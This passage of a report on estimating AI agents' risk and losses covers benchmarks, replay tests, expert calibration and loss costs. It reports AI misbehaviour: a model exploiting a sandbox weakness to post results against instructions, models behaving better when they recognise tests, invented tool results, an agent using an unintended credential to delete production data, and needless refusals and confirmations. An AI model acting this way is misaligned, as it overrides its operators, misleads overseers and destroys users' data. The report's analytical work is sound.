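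The other 800 tasks produced no failures, but this is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.37%, or as many as 73 commands over 19,600 runs a year. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore in the routine work on which the agent has never failed, so more routine tests would narrow the estimate most.

Results on one kind of work don't show how often a model will fail on another. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), models that never failed on patient-record tickets or refunds often failed on confidential fields and planted documents, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and four random rankings would average 0.25. The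 benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, so some disagreement is reasonable, but a company can't treat any one benchmark as a general measure of safety.

The prompt and the product built around a model can greatly change its behaviour, as Qu, Zhang and colleagues found with Claude Code. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a similar result from 60,112 scored answers by six models. One setup split each question into parts for several copies of the model and merged their answers. On questions that test whether a model just tells users what they want to hear, this setup lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study tested answers to questions, not agents with access to databases, but the opposite effects suggest that no standard correction will work for every model.

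Differences in the technical setup also caused most of the largest errors in the study by Williams and colleagues. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, not 21-fold.

Short tests miss failures that take a long time to occur. OpenAI told a long-running internal model to post its results only to Slack, but its benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

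**Recognising the test.** Applying a test result to real use assumes that the agent behaves in much the same way in both settings, which *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls a stationarity assumption. Models can often tell the settings apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Often the format revealed that it was a test, for example a request to produce a file called solution.py.

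A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, but OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but it was about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. In such cases misbehaviour may be more frequent in use than in tests (a test-to-use ratio greater than one), so an analyst shouldn't assume that tests always overstate its frequency.

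The interval of 0.06% to 0.87% assumes 1,000 independent results. If the company ran 100 tasks ten times each, and all three failures came from one task, it has found one task in 100 that the agent sometimes fails. The exact interval for the share of such tasks is 0.03% to 5.4%. Repeating a task mostly shows how consistent the agent is on that task. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to start one data-purging task in all three of its runs on the enterprise benchmark, and those three refusals are little more informative than one.

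Violation rates also depend on the grading rules. Settling some disputed cases after a first version of the enterprise benchmark's results raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

**Model updates.** Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. The company therefore needs to retest its agent after each update. Rates also shifted while a single model was in use, perhaps because users or OpenAI's instructions to the model changed.

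### Replaying real work

A company can avoid several of these problems by building tests from its own records. It can draw a random sample of past runs, restore each to the point just before the agent acted, and let the agent's new version continue in a copy of the system. The sample contains routine and dangerous work in their real proportions.

Tests built from real sessions don't give a reliable estimate of how often a behaviour occurs unless the sessions are selected at random. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that builds tests from 252,557 real sessions with coding and general-purpose agents, but each test set targets a particular bad behaviour. The failure rate on such a set is useful for comparing models, but it will usually be much higher than the rate across all sessions.

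Agents are harder to replay than chats because their tools respond to what they do. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 internal coding sessions. A second model then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and was asked to pick the real one. At first, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge was also a language model, so differences it missed could still affect an agent's behaviour.

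Realistic tests need to be much larger than difficult ones. If the database agent's real rate of destructive commands were 0.03%, a realistic test of 1,000 runs would have a 74% chance of finding none. The company would need about 10,000 runs to expect three. For a failure that occurs once in ten million runs, replaying is impractical unless the company can concentrate on the riskiest cases.

### The six-step method

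*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from a harm scenario and uses benchmark scores to estimate individual steps within it. The paper applies this method mainly to cyberattacks that criminals carry out using AI models.

1. They choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, which they reduce using historical data and plausibility.
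2. They divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate these quantities without AI, from past incidents and other statistics.
4. They match quantities to benchmarks with similar tasks and put the tasks in order of difficulty.
5. They ask experts what value each quantity would take if a given task were the hardest a model could solve. Repeating this for about five tasks gives a curve from benchmark results to probabilities.
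6. They fit distributions to the answers and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation.

For a scenario with *k* steps, the central calculation is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k) × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, and the three steps of an attack have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. That gives eight successful attacks a year, or $8 million in damage at $1 million each. A new model then solves a harder coding task, which, on the experts' curve, raises the second step's probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The estimate rises by $4 million a year, to twelve attacks and $12 million in damage.

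This is a sensible way to use a benchmark because it doesn't treat the score as a probability of harm. But the conversion depends entirely on the experts, and their accuracy needs separate evidence. Murray and colleagues tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. That suggests the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

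The method also works better for estimating the risk from attackers than from agents that overstep. A criminal will try to use everything a model can do, so capability is a reasonable guide to the danger. The database agent was able to delete the database from its first day, so the risk depends on how often it tries. A company adapting the method would need to test behaviour instead of capability. For the step without AI, it could use the error rate of the employees who did the work before.

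Several simplifications make the results less certain than they look. Each quantity depends on a single benchmark. The step probabilities can be multiplied because each is conditional on success at the earlier steps, but the risk model leaves out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If easier attacks attracted twice as many groups, the $12 million would become $24 million. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, many of the estimates will be too low at the same time.

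The simulation varies the experts' estimates of the averages but, unlike the FAIR simulation, doesn't draw a random number of loss events for each year, so it doesn't produce the range of losses in a single year either. A company could add that draw. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates heavy-tailed risks and recommend modelling these separately.

Nobody has yet checked the method's totals against actual harm. Murray and colleagues have applied it in depth only to cyberattacks. One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They propose registering predictions before controlled experiments, which would at least test individual steps.

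### Test scores in place of claims data

Because claims records for agents are so scarce, Trout and colleagues propose pricing insurance with test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". Their outline of a premium is

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust for the system's design and safeguards, and for the industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses from the same cause.

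The proposal bases probability estimates on performance evaluations, which test a particular system under the conditions it will face. It bases severity estimates on incident data, the cost of similar incidents without AI, and deliberate attacks that show how bad a failure can get. Trout and colleagues consider general benchmarks too imprecise for pricing a specific system.

For the database agent, suppose the average loss is $50,000, the profit margin is 20% and the three adjustments are all 1. A probability of 0.3% per run over 20,000 runs gives an expected loss of $3 million and a premium of $3.75 million. Applying the combined factor at its cap of 0.1 reduces the premium to $375,000, and a factor of 0.01 reduces it to $37,500. The formula has no separate term for this factor, although the factor can change the premium a hundredfold.

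Trout and colleagues could reply that a good performance evaluation includes the company's real tasks and controls, so the factor should be close to one. If the approval step was running during the test, the score already reflects it, so an insurer that also gave a discount for it in the system adjustment would count it twice.

Losses from attacks also need a separate calculation. Performance evaluations don't include attackers, and the proposal uses attacks mainly to estimate severity. Neither provides the number of attacks per year, which, judging by the GitHub figures, varies enormously between targets.

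When test scores determine insurance prices, companies also have an incentive to get good scores. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If a company ran the full set of tests 20 times and submitted only the best result, it would have a 64% chance of a perfect score. The insurer or an independent auditor should therefore run the tests, or at least see all the results. Trout and colleagues recommend outside audits and frequent retesting. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which has a commercial interest in this kind of assessment but would also lose money if the scores were badly wrong.

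Unlike a single company, an insurer can compare predictions with claims from many customers. If tests predicted 6,000 losses across 100 similar companies and the companies reported 120, the combined factor would be about 0.02. If the losses were independent, the factor would lie between roughly 0.017 and 0.024, a much narrower range than the database company could get from its own half-year without a loss. But if most of the 100 agents ran on the same model, one bad update could change the factor for all of them.

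## Expert estimates and calibration training

The hypothetical company with the database agent can count its canary hits, but it has no record of the misbehaving runs its canaries missed. It also can't tell from its logs how the next version of the model will behave, or how many customers would sue after a deletion that hasn't happened. Somebody has to estimate all of these, and the estimates can matter more than anything the company has counted. If an engineer puts the canaries' catch rate between 40% and 60%, the ten canary runs a year imply 17 to 25 misbehaving runs. If the engineer puts it between 5% and 50%, the range widens to the 20 to 200 calculated earlier.

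Researchers call the structured collection of such estimates expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes elicitation as partly a way to make up for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need. It also notes that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. Before giving a range, the engineer should therefore see the earlier comparison with the monitor, which suggested that the canaries catch at most about a quarter of misbehaving runs.

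### Calibration and informativeness

An expert is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches results. About 90% of their 90% intervals should contain the true value, and events they give a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time.

Calibration alone doesn't make an expert useful. Someone who put every catch rate between 0% and 100% would never be wrong but would tell the company nothing. An expert could reach a hit rate of exactly 90% by giving nine intervals too wide to miss the true value and one that can't include it. Estimates also need to be informative. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explains that narrow intervals are more informative than wide ones. The two aims conflict because the easiest way to include the true value more often is to widen the interval.

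The simplest score for intervals is the hit rate, the share that contain the true value. Suppose an engineer gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities and 12 of them contain the true value. The hit rate is 60%, and a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tests, so the engineer is almost certainly overconfident. A result of 16 out of 20 is harder to interpret, because a calibrated expert would get 16 or fewer 13% of the time, while someone whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 75% of the time would get 16 or more 41% of the time.

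For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Suppose three engineers forecast, for each of 20 weeks, whether the database agent will attempt a forbidden command. The agent makes an attempt in one of the ten weeks of routine work and in four of the ten weeks that involve moving data between systems.

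| | Forecast for routine weeks | Forecast for data-moving weeks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Second engineer | 10% | 40% | 0.165 |
| Third engineer | 1% | 90% | 0.294 |

The first two engineers are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because they know which weeks are riskier. The third also knows this, but exaggerates the differences so much that they score worse than someone who gives the same number every week.

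The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If an agent has a 1% chance of destroying a database in a given year, an expert who correctly says 1% can expect a score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% can expect 0.00998. The second expert understates the risk tenfold, but it would take a very long record to tell the two apart.

### A training session

Calibration training tries to make people's stated confidence match their hit rate. *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies* describes a course that researchers gave to a team of experts before asking them about plant disease in heather production. A course of this type goes roughly as follows:

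1. Participants give 90% intervals for a set of trivia questions, such as the length of the Danube or the weight of a blue whale.
2. The trainer reveals the answers. Participants count their hits, explain how they arrived at their ranges and look for where they went wrong. One common cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind.
3. Participants check each new range with the equivalent-bet test, which the heather researchers took from Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who has popularised calibration training.
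4. They argue against their own estimates by imagining that the answer turned out to lie outside the range and explaining why. This adapts the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and looks for the reasons.
5. They answer another set of questions, and repeat the process until their hit rate is close to 90%.

In the equivalent-bet test, the engineer who put the catch rate between 40% and 60% chooses between two ways to win $1,000. The first pays if a thorough audit later finds a catch rate within that range. The second pays if the engineer draws a winning ball from a bag of ten, nine of which win. An engineer who would rather draw a ball is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. One who would rather bet on the audit should narrow it.

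If the engineer argued against the estimate, they would probably reduce its lower end, because they would have to consider the runs that never come near a canary.

### Evidence on overconfidence and training

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to estimate general-knowledge quantities by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but about a third did in the groups they later trained. After feedback, this fell to about a fifth, a large improvement but still ten times the expected rate. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips later reviewed similar studies and found widespread overconfidence.

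Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* summarises an argument that researchers pick too many tricky questions whose answers are exceptions to the usual pattern. When they instead draw questions at random from a natural environment, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. A company that tests its own experts should therefore draw questions at random from its records rather than pick the most surprising incidents.

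Hubbard reports that about half a day of training is enough for most participants to become calibrated or nearly so. In one of his tests, trained analysts were close to calibrated on predictions about the technology industry, while their firm's untrained clients were overconfident. This is encouraging because the predictions were about the analysts' own field. However, Hubbard sells the training, and the analysts may have differed from the clients in ways other than training.

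A forecasting tournament that began in 2011 provides stronger evidence. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had five university teams predict political, economic and military events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The gain is modest, and some of it may have come from parts of the course that didn't cover calibration.

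Laboratory results are mixed. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, 61 people practised a visual task. Calibration improved among those who received feedback on their confidence and worsened in a control group that received feedback on the difficulty level it had reached. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases and were slightly overconfident on average. Feedback didn't significantly improve their calibration. On the cases they got right, residents with feedback were more underconfident than those without it, so the feedback had apparently lowered their confidence without teaching them when to be less confident.

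### From trivia to rare events

Being well calibrated on questions about the length of rivers may not help someone estimate how often an agent will delete a database. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether calibration carries over to other tasks by giving people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

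The training probably corrects a tendency, common to many subjects, to give ranges that are too narrow. An engineer who has learned that they were usually right only 60% of the time when they felt 90% sure can correct for this when estimating canaries as well as rivers. But the training can't supply knowledge about canaries, so an engineer who knows nothing about them should give a very wide range.

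Experts also get almost no feedback on rare events. The tournament questions usually had an answer within 12 months, but an expert who expects a database loss once in 20 years may never find out whether the estimate was right. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters, the people with the best records in such tournaments, can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help an attacker. The workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the field in question, and that such people are very scarce.

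The company can partly address this by asking its experts to forecast quantities it can soon check, such as how many destructive commands the approval step will block next month, or how many planted bad commands a reviewer will miss. An expert who is badly overconfident in these forecasts deserves little trust when estimating the rare loss. A good record is weaker evidence that the expert can be trusted, because the rare loss may have causes that never appear in an ordinary month.

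### Confidence without a test

Without such a test, a company may trust whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has studied expert judgement since the 1980s, writes in Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with status or citations. A survey by the security company RSA suggests that confidence is not a reliable guide either.

RSA (2026) surveyed 2,551 leaders in security, technology and related areas across nine countries. An AI agent had caused a security incident in 40.7% of their organisations. Among the surveyed leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident (Hinton, 2026, *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*).

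RSA suggests that companies may have invested in finding their agents after an incident, which could justify their confidence, or that they may have been more confident than their control warranted. The number of agents could also explain part of the gap, since the incident rate was 19% in organisations with fewer than 100 agents and 64% in those with more than 10,000. If companies with many agents also tend to be more confident, confidence and incident rates would rise together even if confidence had no effect on incidents. A company that can find all its agents will probably also notice more of the incidents involving them.

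The survey doesn't measure calibration, because the leaders gave no probabilities and nobody checked whether they could find their agents. The 49% is not a yearly frequency, since RSA set no time limit and did not define "AI agent" or "security incident". The figures do support RSA's advice that insurers should ask a company for evidence instead of its rating of itself. Such evidence could include an inventory of its agents and test results showing how quickly it can revoke their access. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a similar mismatch in another survey, which found 94% confidence but only 33% of agents restricted to the access they need.

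### Cooke's method

Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, weights experts by how well they answer questions from their own field. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease, and *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 application to information-security risks.

The experts first answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. The database company could ask how many runs touched a canary in a particular month, or how long it took to restore a backup in the last drill. For each question, the expert gives a value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent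 seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ ÷ pₖ)

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. For two engineers who answer 20 seed questions, the calibration scores might be as follows:

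| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Engineer B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12.4 | 0.006 |

Engineer B's hit rate is 12 out of 20, as in the earlier example. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get about 80 times B's weight. The final estimate is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, so it would be almost entirely A's.

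Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared this method with equal weights in 49 studies involving 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers randomly among the experts on each panel and found that the real experts differed far more than chance would explain.

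The gain came from narrower distributions. Equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports the same trade-off in a World Health Organization project, where Cooke's weights had the better combined score in only 62% of cases. A company that mainly fears understating a loss might reasonably prefer the wider, equally weighted distribution.

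*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier tests of the method for setting and judging the weights with the same seed questions, and for judging them by the formula that produced them. Testing on separate questions fixes only the first problem. Cooke and colleagues' results on how close the medians came to the truth are more persuasive, because the formula doesn't reward that closeness. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for distributions and combining them properly, which any company can do without seed questions.

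Seed questions from one company's logs also have the weakness that their answers can share a cause. If a badly worded prompt made the agent behave unusually for six months, every question about those months would have a surprising answer, and a well-calibrated engineer could get many of them wrong. In Calleo's simulations of related seed questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The company should therefore take its questions from different agents, periods and types of event, though it may struggle to find enough.

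### Averages and group discussions

Equal weights are simpler, but the result depends on what the company averages. Suppose one engineer puts the catch rate between 5% and 15%, and another between 60% and 80%. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 32.5% to 47.5%, a range both engineers consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues call averaging in this way a common and rather severe mistake. Averaging the two probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities, so the company can see that its engineers disagree and try to find out why.

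Averaging single best guesses has a similar problem. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of their combined distributions were close to the true number. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that errors in experts' point forecasts seem to have very heavy tails. A few extreme guesses can therefore dominate the average, and adding more experts may not stabilise it.

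Experts can also discuss their estimates as a group, but in an open discussion they may end up agreeing with the most dominant person. The Delphi method avoids this by having experts revise their estimates anonymously over several rounds, while a facilitator tells them what the others answered. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that Delphi estimates may converge without becoming more accurate, and that experts who can't talk to each other have difficulty clearing up misunderstandings.

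Hanea and colleagues tested a compromise called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) in the IARPA tournament. Each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses them, without aiming for agreement. Each expert then makes a second estimate anonymously, and the analyst combines these mathematically. Murray and colleagues use the same protocol in their six-step method for modelling AI risks. They ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then for their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

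An analyst can combine IDEA with Cooke's method by using Cooke's weights in the last step of IDEA. For a company with four or five engineers and few good seed questions, IDEA with equally weighted distributions seems the sensible choice. IDEA's discussion step is likely to be particularly useful for estimates about agents, since one engineer may count reading a stray credential as misbehaviour and another may count only using it.

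### Language models as estimators

Murray and colleagues also used a language model in place of the experts. They gave it five detailed expert profiles, including one of the leader of a team that simulates attacks, prompted it for an estimate and a rationale under each profile, and averaged the five estimates. The estimates changed sensibly with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and they closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

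*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. For the probabilities in the model, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. However, the simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, and their estimates of risk did not always rise when the AI system in the scenario could solve harder tasks. They also tended to match the more conservative human experts, so the estimated total risk may be too low. Small errors in the same direction compound when factors are multiplied. If each of five factors is 6% too low, their product is 27% too low.

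Simulated experts can also agree with human experts and still be inaccurate, particularly when the human groups disagree with each other. The close agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence of accuracy, because five profiles of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. An analyst who treated them as five independent experts would get too narrow a range.

Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, has not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also describe research in which language models' estimates were biased towards situations that are well represented in their training data. One company's arrangement of canaries is not well represented there. Asking a model how often systems like itself will misbehave is also circular. A model that overlooks a kind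 of failure in its own work may overlook it in the estimate too, and a more capable model might deliberately understate the risk.

The company can still treat a language model as one more expert and give it the same seed questions as the engineers, after making sure it can't look up the answers. If the model does well, it can supply first estimates for dozens of factors, so the engineers can focus on the few that change the result most. The company would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model it adopted.

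## Estimating how large a loss would be

The loss from a deleted database is easier to estimate in parts than as a single figure. The parts include repairs, downtime, lawsuits and lost customers, and different people know about each. Engineers know how long a restore takes, the finance team knows what an hour of downtime costs, and lawyers know what customers could claim.

### The parts of a loss and what limits them

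The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) sorts losses into categories such as business interruption, financial fraud and reputation damage. Some of its other categories, such as cyber extortion, suit criminal attacks better than an agent's mistakes. Five parts cover most of what an agent can cost a company:

| Part | How to estimate it | What limits it | What stays open |
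|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and recovery | Staff hours × hourly cost, plus contractors | Backups the agent can't reach | Data created since the last backup |
| Interruption | Hours offline × profit lost per hour | Practised restores, manual fallbacks | Delays at suppliers |
| Payments made in error | Number × average amount, minus money recovered | Limits per payment and per day | Recipients who won't pay it back |
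| Legal and regulatory cost | Probability of a claim × cost of a claim | Restrictions on the data the agent can read | Decisions by courts and regulators |
| Lost business | Customers who leave × future profit from each | Quick recovery | How customers react |

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. The hypothetical invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices a year, or about 200 per working day. If each payment can be up to $10,000 and a fault affects every invoice, the agent could pay out $2 million in a day. The ceiling is

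most that the agent can pay in error = most it can pay in a day × days until somebody stops it

If staff check the accounts once a week, the ceiling is $10 million over five working days. A separate limit of $50,000 a day would lower it to $250,000, and also checking the accounts daily would lower it to $50,000.

Detection time matters just as much when an agent damages data slowly. An agent that wrongly alters 40 customer records a day leaves 80 to correct if someone notices after two days, and 3,600 if no one notices for 90 days. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, every backup it still has on day 90 will contain errors.

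Legal costs and lost business have no such ceiling, because courts, regulators and customers determine their size. Restricting an agent's access to personal data helps limit legal costs, since fewer people could then have a claim.

### What the PocketOS deletion cost

The April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, a rental management platform, shows how much the size of a loss can depend on recovery. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another credential and found a token that the founder, Jer Crane, had created for managing web domains. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete production data. An analyst should therefore test what an agent's credentials can do, because they may allow much more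 than intended.

Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, the latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving at car rental firms to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane had spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and had contacted lawyers. Crane expected correcting the billing records to take weeks.

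But the data still existed in disaster backups that Railway, the hosting provider, keeps at another site. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the company's interface, and that the customer got all its data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the restore took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive. Most of the interruption therefore seems to have been spent waiting for somebody who could start the restore, even though Crane had publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes.

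Crane's post gives no total cost. It describes more than a day of disruption, a lot of the founder's time and some legal advice, but none of the three months of data was permanently lost. PocketOS's customers also had to do emergency manual work. A FAIR analysis for PocketOS would include the burden on customers only if they claimed compensation or left.

Railway has since changed the command the agent used so that deletions take effect after 48 hours. This limits the damage from a similar mistake if someone notices in time.

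A second copy of the data helps only if the same fault can't destroy it. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Copies in another region did not prevent this, but the fund also had a backup with a different company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). No AI agent was involved, but an agent with broad enough access could cause the same kind of loss.

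Other incidents have a published dollar figure, although it often covers only part of the loss. Xu and colleagues list an agent that got stuck in a loop and used about $47,000 of computing without producing anything. They also list an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about fares, which cost the airline $812. That amount was the passenger's compensation, so it presumably excludes the airline's legal costs. Crane mentions an agent that deleted a content management system, which cost $57,000.

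### Cost per record

A quicker estimate comes from multiplying the number of records at risk by a benchmark cost per record. In its guidance on agents, the FAIR Institute considers an agent that can access 500,000 personal records. At $150 a record, which it gives as an example of an industry benchmark, the estimated loss is $75 million.

This assumes that cost grows in proportion to the number of records, but many costs hardly depend on it. A company needs lawyers and investigators whether it has exposed 2,000 records or 500,000. Suppose that a breach costs $290,000 plus $5 per record:

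| Records | Actual cost | Actual cost per record | Estimate at $150 per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $290,500 | $2,905 | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | $300,000 | $150 | $300,000 |
| 500,000 | $2.79 million | $5.58 | $75 million |

The benchmark is accurate for a breach of 2,000 records, but far too low for smaller breaches and 27 times too high for the largest.

Settlements after very large breaches also suggest that the benchmark of $150 per person is too high for breaches of that size. Xu and colleagues list a $575 million settlement for the Equifax breach, which exposed data on about 147 million people. That is about $4 per person, whereas the benchmark would give a total of $22 billion. The settlement does not include all of Equifax's costs, but the total would have had to be 38 times the settlement to match the benchmark.

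Analysts can allow for this with a power law:

cost = a × recordsᵇ

If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to the power b, doubling the records doubles the cost when b is 1 and less than doubles it when b is lower. Starting from $300,000 for 2,000 records, a b of 0.8 gives about $25 million for 500,000 records, and a b of 0.5 gives $4.7 million. Because the result is so sensitive to b, an analyst needs data on breaches of very different sizes to estimate b.

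The $75 million figure is also based on the agent exposing every record it can access. That is the maximum, and most incidents would probably involve fewer records. The FAIR Institute makes good use of this maximum in another example, where a marketing agent can read only some of a company's customer data and the estimated loss is $200,000. At $150 a record, however, that is only about 1,300 customers, which seems low when the example gives the agent access to data on all active customers in North America.

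The cost of a deleted database depends mainly on how long the data is unavailable and how much of it the company can restore. Cost per record is the wrong measure here because the benchmark is for breaches, in which somebody obtains data they shouldn't have. A deletion doesn't necessarily expose any data.

### Cyber loss data

A company with no losses of its own to draw on can use records of cyber incidents, but these mostly describe other kinds of loss. Xu and colleagues examined 10,037 incidents in the public VERIS Community Database. About 93% exposed private data or secrets, and only 27% disrupted operations (an incident could count as both). They used the database to check that their categories of loss were broad enough, not to estimate costs.

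Other sources do include loss amounts. NetDiligence publishes studies of cyber insurance claims, and Advisen sells a database of cyber losses. The average cost of a data breach is $4.88 million, according to IBM's 2024 report. Xu and colleagues collected 31 public events, most with a dollar figure, to check whether the losses in their model were plausible. Most of the events are ordinary software failures and cyberattacks, and some of the largest figures are uncertain, such as the $2.3 billion for the attack on Change Healthcare, which is the company's own projection.

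An agent's mistake doesn't carry some of the costs of a cyberattack, such as removing an intruder or paying a ransom. It can also create costs that a data thief would not, such as those from a contract the agent had no authority to sign. Total losses in cyber data are therefore a poor guide to losses from agents, but the prices of individual items, such as an hour of emergency database work or a letter notifying a customer, are a much better one.

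Statistics on AI-related fraud are even less relevant to an agent that oversteps its authority. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites $893 million in AI-enabled fraud losses that people reported to the FBI in a year, and a $25.6 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup. In these cases, criminals used AI against their victims, so the figures could help a company estimate its losses from fraud but not the cost of its own agent's mistakes.

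### AI incidents and lawsuits

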